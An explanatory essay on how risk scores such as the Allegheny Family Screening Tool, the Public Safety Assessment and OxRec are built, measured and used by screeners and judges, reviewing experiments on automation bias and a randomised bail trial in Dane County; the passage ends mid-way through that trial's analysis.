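# Risk scores in child protection and criminal justice: who checks the tool and who interprets its output

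## How a risk score reaches a decision

Child protection agencies, probation services and courts often have to act on a guess about the future. A hotline worker has to guess whether a child is in danger at home, and a judge whether a defendant will come back for trial. Many now use statistical tools to help. A tool uses facts about a person from a database or questionnaire to produce a risk score, and a human then decides what to do. The score is a number, or a band such as "high", that estimates how likely a defined event is.

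A risk score affects a case only when a screener, probation officer or judge acts on it, and these people can defer to it, ignore it or correct it. Public argument has mostly been about the tools themselves, especially whether they make worse mistakes about Black people than about white people. That was the charge against COMPAS, a commercial US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Judging how well people use the scores first requires knowing what appears on their screen, who put it there and what it measures.

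### One report about a child

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has about 1.2 million residents, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by the county's Department of Human Services, it was the first tool of its kind in child welfare. The county commissioned it from a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The department runs the database behind it, sets the policy on what each score triggers and employs the people who use it.

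Suppose a teacher phones to say that a nine-year-old boy keeps arriving at school hungry and in dirty clothes. He lives with his mother and three-year-old sister. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe what happens to such a report. (Two of the three helped build the AFST, so they know it well but have a stake in it.) State employees classify the report first. A report alleging abuse, as Pennsylvania law defines it, becomes a Child Protective Services report, which the county must investigate. A report alleging neglect becomes a General Protective Services report, which the county may legally dismiss. The teacher has described neglect, so the county can either screen the report in, which means someone will investigate, or screen it out. The software scores abuse reports too, but staff use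 the score only when they have this choice.

A call screener then confirms the details with the caller, adds anyone else in the household and checks the names against the county's Data Warehouse, according to an April 2024 paper by Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day. The warehouse links records from 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and addiction services, and jail bookings, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Someone entered each of these records, such as a jail clerk booking an adult, a hospital clerk completing a birth record or a caseworker closing an earlier investigation. The records don't include therapy that a parent pays for privately, and critics object that a person's presence in them can be a sign of poverty more than of danger.

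Then the screener runs the AFST. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) documents the inputs of the tool's second version. The developers began with 451 variables describing the child, the family, the alleged perpetrator and the report. They used LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors which add little, to select 126 of them and give each a weight. The 126 include the number of reports about the child in the past 90 days, the months a parent has spent in the county jail, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. The tool sets a variable to zero when its data are missing, so a family new to the county may look rather like one with an uneventful past, although the developers added markers for missing data in many categories.

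From these weights the model estimates, for each child in the home, the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. (The first version also predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again. The developers dropped that prediction, partly because frequent calls about the same issue in custody disputes could produce high scores.) The software converts the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the child records, so a 20 places a child among the 5% with the highest predicted chance of removal. A 20 does not mean a 20% chance of removal, or twice the risk of a 10. The screen displays only the highest score in the household, so a report about the boy may show his sister's score.

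What the screener sees next depends on the children's ages as well as the score. Under the rules the county described in April 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the application preselects screening in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, the screener sees "low-risk protocol", and the application preselects screening out. In all other cases the screener sees the number and gets no recommendation. If the teacher's report scores 9, the screener will see the number, because the sister is only three. If it scores 18, the screener will see "high-risk protocol" and won't know whether the score was 18, 19 or 20.

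The screener makes a recommendation, which a supervisor reviews. Supervisors may override a default, meaning they decide against the score or its attached recommendation, and the county reports that they do so regularly. The high-risk default has been harder to override than the low-risk one. In the second version, as Vaithianathan and colleagues describe it, a supervisor who screened out a high-risk report had to justify this in writing, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screening in a low-risk report needed no supervisor's approval. The county has also widened the low-risk protocol. In April 2019 it applied to scores of 10 or below where every child was at least 12, about 4% of reports. Later that year the county extended it to scores up to 12 and children from the age of seven. A household could therefore go from no recommendation to a recommended screen-out with no change in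 its history or score.

If the county screens the report in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, speaks to teachers and relatives, and has to finish within 60 days. The investigator and a supervisor decide whether to open a case, and a judge decides on any removal. Investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can affect these later stages only by influencing which families are investigated. Screeners get little information back from these stages. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before the AFST, screeners did not learn what happened to the families whose reports they had decided on, except in rare cases where a child died, so they had little opportunity to improve.

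### One arrest

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) supports the decision whether to release an arrested person before trial, and on what conditions. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, developed it. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the researchers tested hundreds of candidate factors and kept the nine that predicted best across jurisdictions. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes the rules for using the tool, lists them in *How the PSA Works*: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, missed court dates before that, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. Each factor carries points, and the totals yield two scores from 1 to 6, one for failing to appear in court and one for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no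 flag for a new violent arrest.

Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting and book him into jail. A member of the pretrial staff looks up the nine factors. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows staff to use only official records of adult cases, not what the man tells them, and bars them from scoring him while the state or national database is down. Much of this work is clerical, but some of it calls for judgement. If his file does not show whether a conviction from another state was a misdemeanour or a felony, the staff member checks that state's statute and, if it is still unclear, counts a misdemeanour. A hearing he missed eighteen months ago counts only if the court took some action, such as issuing a warrant, and did not withdraw it the same day. If he has pleaded guilty to an earlier charge but has not yet been sentenced, staff in some jurisdictions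 will record a conviction and staff in others a pending charge, depending on when local rules treat a case as closed.

Software calculates the scores. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate them by hand and requires continuing checks on scoring accuracy. The judge receives the three scores separately, along with the result for each factor, and can therefore see why a score is high. Before a jurisdiction starts using the PSA, its officials must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Programs such as the *PSA Scoring App* build the matrix into the report. Because each jurisdiction writes its own matrix, two people with identical scores can receive different recommendations in neighbouring counties. Judges may depart from the recommendations.

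The Dutch probation services used a third tool, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), from 2018 until February 2026, when they paused it because of faults. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, a probation officer first investigates the person's circumstances through interviews and judicial records, then answers 13 multiple-choice questions on matters such as age, gender, health, education and earlier offences. The software returns percentages for any reoffending and for violent reoffending, each within one year and within two. It also sorts the two-year figures into bands, with "high" starting at 50% for any reoffending and 30% for violent reoffending. The officer compares the result with their own judgement and writes the advice, which goes to the client, the prosecutor and the judge with the OxRec result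 in an appendix. The officer and then the judge therefore interpret the same score, and the judge reads it alongside the officer's account of it.

Most of these tools are simple statistical models, although people often discuss them as artificial intelligence. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on criminal courts and concluded that most deployed tools use classical statistics, not machine learning. The only machine-learning tool they could identify in use belonged to Pennsylvania's parole board. The PSA's weights appear to come from a logistic regression, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The company behind COMPAS publishes little about how it works, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is close to a weighted sum. Criminal justice tools probably use simple models because complex ones help mainly with images, sound or text, and these tools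 usually have only an age, a criminal record and a few other facts as inputs. The AFST has many more inputs, yet its developers found that two more complex methods predicted no better than LASSO. They preferred LASSO partly because a list of weights is easier to check and fix.

### What "high risk" means

In an invented example, a county receives 1,000 reports, and 100 of them end in a child's removal within two years. The tool places 200 of the reports in its top band, and 50 of those end in removal.

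| Band | Reports | Removals | Share ending in removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| All others | 800 | 50 | 6.25% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The tool is useful here, since removal is four times as common in the top band as outside it. But only one in four reports labelled "high risk" ends in removal, so a screener who sees only the label could wrongly conclude that the child will probably have to leave home. The same screener could also relax about a report without the label, although half of all removals come from those reports. Those removals are spread over 800 reports, so each report looks safe. The label also doesn't measure how serious the teacher's allegation is or whether the boy is safe tonight. It is based largely on the household's recorded past and refers to a two-year period.

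The real figures for the second version of the AFST were higher. Vaithianathan and colleagues tested the model on reports held back from its training. It flagged 23.8% of them as high risk, and 47.6% of the flagged reports led to a child's placement outside the home within two years. These made up 53.7% of all the reports that ended in placement, so the flag missed nearly half. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child records but flag almost a quarter of reports, partly because one high-scoring child is enough to flag a whole household.

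Somebody has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as high. If the invented county narrowed its top band to 100 reports and 35 of them ended in removal, a high score would mean a 35% chance of removal, but the other 65 removals would fall outside the band. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a needless investigation does to a family compared with a missed case. No statistic can settle that, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice as normative.

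Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure of a tool's quality. If the top band counts as a prediction of removal, the invented tool is correct for 800 reports (the 50 removals inside the band and the 750 non-removals outside it). A tool that never flagged anybody would be correct for 900. Researchers therefore mostly report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, when a report that ended in removal is compared with one that did not, the removal report is in the higher band about 42% of the time, and the two share a band half of the time. Counting each tie as half a success gives an AUC of 0.67.

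That is a realistic value. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The second version of the AFST reached 0.76. Its developers had claimed 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version, but later conceded that this was too high because some children in the training data had siblings in the test data.

The AUC measures only ranking. If a tool doubled every probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a reader who took the percentages at face value would be badly misled. Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match what happens, so in a well-calibrated tool, about 10% of people given a 10% probability go on to have the outcome. Calibration matters a good deal for a tool like OxRec, which gives the officer percentages, but very few validation studies report it.

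### The outcome behind the score

A more basic difficulty is that the target outcome, the recorded event that a tool predicts, can differ from what its score is said to measure. The county's web page describes the AFST score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts removal by court order. A removal happens only if someone reports the family, an investigator finds grounds and a judge agrees, so the target outcome leaves out harm that nobody notices and includes unnecessary removals. Criminal courts face a similar problem with rearrest, which depends on where the police look as well as on what people do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in studies of outcomes such as failure to appear, which courts record for themselves.

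The AFST's developers acknowledged that their model might predict how the system responds instead of the underlying danger, so they tried to test it against hospital records. Children on high-risk reports had 1.46 times the odds of a hospital encounter for an abusive injury. The link was weaker for Black children (1.23) than for others (1.60). As a check, the developers also looked at cancer, which abuse does not cause, and saw no strong correlation overall. Among non-Black children, though, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly higher than the 1.60 for abusive injury. The cancer estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), but the hospital data still give only moderate support to the idea that the score tracks abuse specifically.

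Some outcomes are visible only for people whom the system treated in a certain way, a problem known as selective labels. The AFST's developers had 82,211 records of children in reports, but they trained and tested the second version on only the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. The placement rates above therefore describe reports that screeners had thought worth investigating, and may not hold for the rest.

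The screener wants to know what will happen to this child if nobody visits. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a study of language models as risk predictors, defines the target for a child welfare hotline as the risk of a new report if the county screens the child out. The outcomes of investigated families may be a poor guide to that risk. If an investigator arranges drug treatment for a mother and the children stay safely at home, the records will show a good outcome, even though the case might have ended badly without the visit.

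In bail decisions, researchers can observe rearrest only for defendants whom judges released. They can estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded history. But if judges jailed some defendants because of something not in the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom, the two groups differ and the assumption fails.

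### Three questions about a tool and its user

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a notation for what the tool and the human each have to go on. *Y* is the outcome, such as a rearrest. *X* stands for the recorded facts. *U* stands for relevant facts that the data do not contain, and ε for noise, meaning cues that carry little or no information but sway people anyway. The tool's prediction is a function of the recorded facts alone:

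Ŷ_M = f(*X*)

The human's prediction draws on all three:

Ŷ_H = g(*X*, *U*, ε)

In the case of the teacher's report, *X* includes any earlier reports about the family. *U* might be the teacher's remark that a grandmother has just moved in to help, and noise might be the screener's tiredness at the end of a shift. The human therefore has more useful information than the tool but is also exposed to more that can mislead them, and *U* can be hard to tell from noise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse as an example of *U* and demeanour as an example of noise, but a defendant's bowed head could be either, and only data on outcomes could show which.

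These symbols let us separate three questions that people often conflate when they argue about risk scores. The first is whether the tool predicts well, meaning that Ŷ_M is close to *Y*. The second is whether it predicts better than people do, meaning that Ŷ_M is closer to *Y* than Ŷ_H is. The third is whether people make better decisions, *D*, when they have the tool's output. Answering it requires comparing what people decide alone (D_H) with what they decide with that output (D_H+M).

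Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A tool can predict fairly well and still do no better than an experienced judge. It can also predict better than the judge and still fail to improve decisions, because the judge disregards it or follows it even where *U* should have counted against it (over-reliance known as automation bias). Decisions also depend on more than predictions. A judge passing sentence may consider retribution and deterrence, and a screener may think that a family needs a food parcel more than an investigator. Someone who overrides the tool may therefore still accept its estimate of the risk.

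For the same reason, the agreement rate (the share of cases in which the human decision matches the tool's output) is weak evidence by itself that the tool influences decisions. Suppose screeners in the invented county investigate 150 of the 200 reports in the top band, so their agreement rate in that band is 75%. If they would have picked the same 150 without the tool, it did not affect which of those reports they investigated.

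## Laboratory and vignette experiments

Experiments are the cleanest way to compare decisions made with and without a score. Researchers write a set of cases, called vignettes, show the score to a randomly chosen half of the participants, and compare the two halves' answers. Much of the theory about how screeners and judges treat risk scores comes from experiments, and its central idea, automation bias, comes from aviation.

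### Pilots, students and a faulty aid

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied two kinds of error that people make when a computer helps them monitor instruments. People make a commission error when they act on a wrong prompt without checking it, or despite evidence against it. They make an omission error when they miss a problem because the computer did not flag it.

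*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of both errors on 80 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when certain events occurred. Half the students had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong prompt on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could err and that the gauges and map were always right.

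Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, although they could have caught each mistake by checking the gauges or map.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students who did not. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and about six fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. At these rates, if students had relied just as heavily on an aid that was wrong about a fifth of the time, it would have done as much harm as good. Evidence of automation bias therefore doesn't prove that people would do better without a tool, because the tool's benefits may outweigh the bias.

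In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such errors to how people divide their attention. A person doing several tasks at once attends less to the one a machine seems to be handling, and may even look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. If they are right, people should be most prone to automation bias when they are busy and the machine is usually reliable, and both experts and novices should be prone to it.

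A sense of responsibility seems to matter too. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Those who felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create that feeling by imposing accountability on some of the pilots, performance did not change significantly.

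Other remedies did little better. In a second experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs. Having a partner did not reduce either kind of error, though the partners also had arithmetic problems to solve. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference, and neither did telling students that they must check each one. Only training that explained the two errors helped. It cut the number of wrong prompts that students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. The result for pairs is discouraging for agencies that rely on a second person to catch errors, although a supervisor who reviews a finished recommendation has a different job from a partner with other tasks to do.

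Unlike screeners and judges, these students could also check a prompt against a gauge that was always right, so anyone who followed a wrong prompt had plainly made a mistake. If the AFST gives the hungry boy's household an 18, the screener can't look up whether a court will remove one of the children. The screener can only ask whether the teacher's account fits the score, and if it doesn't, the score might still be the better guide. Researchers therefore need evidence that deference to a risk score made decisions worse before they can call it a bias.

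### Ignoring the score or starting from it

People can also trust a tool too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it outperform a human. They called this algorithm aversion. People seem to forgive a human forecaster's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

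Anchoring is older than either idea and is not specific to machines. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The wheel was rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. A first number can therefore affect a judgement even when it is obviously irrelevant.

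Suppose a probation officer would put a man's chance of reoffending at 20%, and the tool's figure is 60%. Automation bias would lead the officer to write down a figure close to 60% and give too little weight to what the man said in his interview. If the tool had given 5%, the same officer might have stopped looking for signs of trouble. Algorithm aversion would keep the officer near 20%, especially after a case in which the tool had been badly wrong. Anchoring would move the officer to a figure in between, perhaps 45%, and an inaccurate 60% would shift the estimate as much as an accurate one. The shift should also be larger if the officer sees the 60% before forming a view.

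An officer who writes 45% may be anchored, or may have sensibly averaged two sources that each contain useful information, and a single answer can't show which. Sensible use differs from bias in that people rely on a tool more when it is more accurate.

### Lay people predicting pretrial outcomes

*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an experiment with 554 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants whom US courts had released before trial, and estimated the chance that each had been rearrested or had missed court. The profiles gave the defendant's age, race, gender, offence type, and past arrests, convictions and failures to appear. A randomly chosen group also saw a risk score. The researchers had built the tool that produced the score, using the same details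 except race and gender. Its AUC of 0.67 was similar to that of tools in use.

They graded each estimate with a formula called the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

Each prediction is scored as 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. For a defendant who complied, a prediction of 20% scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and a prediction of 80% scores 0.36. People get the highest expected score by stating what they really believe, and the researchers tied a small cash bonus to the score.

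| Who predicts | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| Human with tool | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

A false positive here is a prediction above the 50% threshold for a defendant who committed no violation. The score helped people, but on average they would have done better by copying it. Seeing the score closed nearly 60% of the gap in average reward between the unaided group and the tool. Only 23.7% of the people who saw it did better than the tool over their 25 cases.

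To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen divided the distance they moved by the distance they could have moved:

influence = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*)

For a given defendant, *t* is the average estimate of people who saw the score, *c* is the average estimate of people who did not, and *r* is the tool's prediction. In the probation example, the estimate moves from 20% to 45% when the tool predicts 60%, so the influence is 25/40, or about 0.63. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so people gave the score somewhat more weight than their own judgement. This effect is large and doesn't look like general algorithm aversion.

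Yet participants relied on the tool without being able to tell how accurate it was. Each saw 25 cases, and the tool did well on some participants' cases and badly on others', but their ratings of its accuracy were not significantly related to its performance. The participants who were most confident in their own predictions tended to do worse. These findings weaken the common argument that a human can be left to judge when to trust the score.

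The score also affected estimates about Black and white defendants differently. Its influence was about the same for both groups when it was lower than the unaided estimate. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, which Green and Chen describe as a 25.9% stronger influence. The resulting difference in the estimates was modest. The score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076). A separate analysis that treated each prediction individually did find a significant difference.

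Participants also raised the tool's risk estimate more often for Black defendants (30.0% of predictions) than for white defendants (22.0%). Race did not significantly predict these increases once the researchers accounted for other facts, such as previous arrests and convictions. Participants seem to have raised the estimate when they saw a long record, although the tool had already counted it. A judge could make the same mistake with a PSA report, which lists the factors beside the scores.

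Later that year, Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* tested different ways of presenting the score to 1,156 people, each of whom assessed 40 defendants. One version filled in the tool's answer in advance, much as the AFST preselects a recommendation. In others, participants saw an explanation of the score or learned the true outcome after each case. In another, they gave their own estimate before seeing the score and could then revise it. This version produced the most accurate predictions. The result supports asking for an estimate first as a precaution against anchoring, although writing one down may also have made people read the profile more carefully. No version led people to match their reliance to the tool's accuracy or removed the racial differences.

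*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which lay people assessed 50 defendants each. An algorithm showed the risk score only when it estimated that the score would be more accurate than the participant's own prediction. Participants made better decisions this way than when they received advice in every case.

In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (2019), Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi also asked lay people to predict whether defendants would reoffend before trial, but found that machine advice had only a small effect. Participants followed the advice more when the researchers paid them to follow it, but not when they learned the outcome of each case or were paid for correct predictions. The result may differ from Green and Chen's partly because participants answered yes or no instead of giving a percentage. If advice moves someone's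 estimate from 20% to 40%, their percentage answer changes, but they would probably still answer no to a yes-or-no question.

### From a prediction to a decision

A judge's decision depends on both how much risk the judge predicts and how much the judge will tolerate. A score could therefore improve judges' predictions and also change their decisions by making them less tolerant of risk.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh risk in their decisions. In their experiment with 2,140 lay people, some decided whether to release defendants, and others whether to approve government loans for home improvements. The researchers compared people with and without a score at the same level of perceived risk. In the bail task, people who saw the score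 reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, the score made people more cautious at every level of risk, and they gave out 8.3% less aid. The score also made people's predictions more accurate in both tasks, so a county that evaluates a tool only on whether it improves predictions would miss these changes in how people decide.

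Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan ran one of the few experiments with real judges. They asked 340 judges to sentence a defendant in a written case, and varied whether he was relatively poor or relatively well off and whether the file included a risk assessment. According to Green and Chen, the assessment made judges more likely to incarcerate the poorer defendant and less likely to incarcerate the richer one. One possible explanation is that judges who saw no score treated poverty as a reason for leniency, while a risk assessment led them to see it as a source of future crime.

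The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because it recorded only the sentences. The judges may have come to believe that the poorer man was more dangerous, or they may have given more weight to a belief about his dangerousness that hadn't changed. Either way, a tool that gave both men the same score could widen the gap between their sentences, and an audit of the tool alone would not reveal this.

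In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for a related pattern, selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it doesn't. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The 904 participants in the second were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. In the third, with 1,345 civil servants, selective adherence did not appear.

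Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that the civil servants were careful because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The safest reading is that ordinary citizens showed selective adherence in one experiment, which is not enough to assume that officials do the same. The experiments also tested automation bias more narrowly than Skitka's did. They measured whether people trust a machine more than an expert, so someone who trusted both equally, and too much, would not have counted as biased.

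### People against COMPAS

These experiments don't show whether people should follow the tool. In a widely discussed 2018 study challenging COMPAS, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave lay people recruited online short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend within two years. Each description contained seven facts, including age, sex and criminal history. The majority answer for each defendant was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. This suggested that courts gained little by paying for the tool.

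Green and Chen point out that Dressel and Farid's result came from pooling a crowd's predictions, which cancels out some individual errors. The same data showed that a typical individual did slightly worse than COMPAS, which matters because a defendant at a bail hearing usually faces one judge.

In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under the same conditions. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, which is feedback that no judge gets. When Lin and colleagues removed the feedback, the tools had a clearer advantage. The tools also did better than people on three other sets of cases, and when the descriptions contained more information.

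Feedback probably helped because it taught people the base rate of reoffending among these defendants, which lay people often have little idea of. The 300 defendants in Green and Chen's second experiment had a violation rate of 32.3%, so answering "30%" every time, without reading any profiles, would have earned an average reward of about 0.78. The participants, most of whom had the tool's help, averaged 0.768. They may still have ranked defendants sensibly, since setting every estimate too high lowers the Brier reward even when the ranking is good. In the first experiment, unaided estimates above the tool's were too high by an average of 25 points relative to the tool, while those below it were too low by 11.

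In the second experiment, however, people who saw the score and then learned each defendant's outcome did no better than people who were given neither the score nor the outcomes. Even a good tool will look wrong when a defendant it rated at 30% risk misses court. Some participants may have stopped trusting the tool for that reason, as the theory of algorithm aversion predicts.

### How far the results carry

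Most of these participants were not professionals. Green and Chen defend using lay people because judges show many of the same cognitive and racial biases as everyone else, and because lay people in their own earlier experiments behaved much like judges who use risk scores in practice. The 2021 paper *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* cautions that crowd workers do not represent experts and usually make predictions without having to decide anything. The Dutch experiments support this caution, since citizens and civil servants got different results on similar tests.

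More seriously, the case summaries in Green and Chen's experiments gave participants almost no information that the tool lacked, apart from the defendant's race and gender. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, participants had *X* but no *U*. The summaries did not include details such as a defendant's new job or a grandmother moving in with a family. With so little extra information, participants could hardly have improved on the score, so it is unsurprising that their departures from it made predictions worse. These experiments can show that people misjudge a tool's accuracy, but they are a poor test of whether a judge should ever override it.

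The stakes were also low. In Green and Chen's first experiment the average bonus was $1.54, and no participant had to worry about sending someone to jail or reading in the newspaper that a child had died. With more at stake, a real screener might check a score more carefully, or might follow it to avoid blame if something goes wrong. Most participants worked alone. Skitka's participants worked in pairs, but they had no supervisor to persuade and no prosecutor or defence lawyer arguing over what the score meant.

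Some experiments also show the same person scores for some cases but not others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, a 2025 paper, warns that people tend to keep their decisions consistent from one case to the next. A judge who sees a score in half of her cases may apply what she learns from them to the rest, or may keep to her old habits throughout. Either way, the experiment doesn't show what she would do if every file came with a score.

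These differences may help explain why lay people in the laboratory moved their risk estimates about 60% of the way towards a score, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that the tools have had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. Both findings can be true, because a judge can revise an estimate of risk a good deal and still give the same sentence.

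## Randomised trials in a court and a child protection agency

A trial in a working court or agency avoids many of these weaknesses, because professionals make the decisions and those decisions affect real defendants and children. The software calculates a score for every case, but researchers show the professionals the score only in randomly chosen cases. The two groups of cases should then be alike, on average, in everything else, including facts that no database records. If one group does better by more than chance would explain, showing the score caused the difference.

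Randomised trials distinguish people's decisions with a tool from their decisions without it more cleanly than other designs do. A county that compares the year before it adopted a tool with the year after may mistake the effect of a new director for the effect of the tool. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) used software that could display scores in one county's morning meetings but not in its afternoon ones. They had to assume that the two sets of meetings would have changed in the same way without the scores, which is the kind of assumption that randomisation makes unnecessary.

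These trials measure the effect of making a score available. Nobody has to follow it or even look at it, so a null result could mean that the advice was poor or that people ignored good advice.

### A judge in Dane County

Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in a criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. They first reported it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). The fullest analysis is *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025).

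At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge can release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. Some defendants pay the bail and are released, while some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held. A local formula combined the three PSA scores with other information to recommend one of the two options. In each case, the judge had an even chance of receiving the scores and the recommendation. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

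| Judge's decision | Judge without PSA (943 cases) | Judge with PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, as the PSA recommended | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
| Cash bail, as the PSA recommended | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |
| Signature bond, against the PSA | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Cash bail, against the PSA | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of the cases in which the judge had not seen it, so most of the agreement in the second column would have happened anyway. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The share of defendants facing cash bail barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%. The recommendation seems to have changed which defendants faced cash bail more than it changed how many did.

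These changes did not make the judge's decisions measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or is arrested again. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. They found no significant change in either error, or in the total, for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. Results were similar for men and women and for white and non-white defendants. They also found no sign that seeing the PSA's recommendation made the judge better at deciding when to override it.

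### Comparing the tool with the judge

Selective labels make false positives hard to count, because nobody finds out how a defendant given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore estimated the change in false positives instead of their number.

Defendants who would behave well on a signature bond either get one, in which case the researchers can observe their good behaviour (true negatives, TN), or face cash bail (false positives, FP). Randomisation makes the total of the two about the same whether or not the judge sees the PSA:

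FP_with + TN_with = FP_alone + TN_alone

Rearranging gives the change in false positives in terms of numbers that the researchers can observe:

FP_with − FP_alone = TN_alone − TN_with

Suppose that, out of every 1,000 defendants, the judge alone gives a signature bond to 600 who then behave well, and the judge with the PSA gives one to 615. The number who would behave well on a signature bond is the same either way, so the number given cash bail needlessly must have fallen by 15. It could have fallen from 100 to 85 or from 50 to 35. Those totals can't be known, but the comparison needs only the difference.

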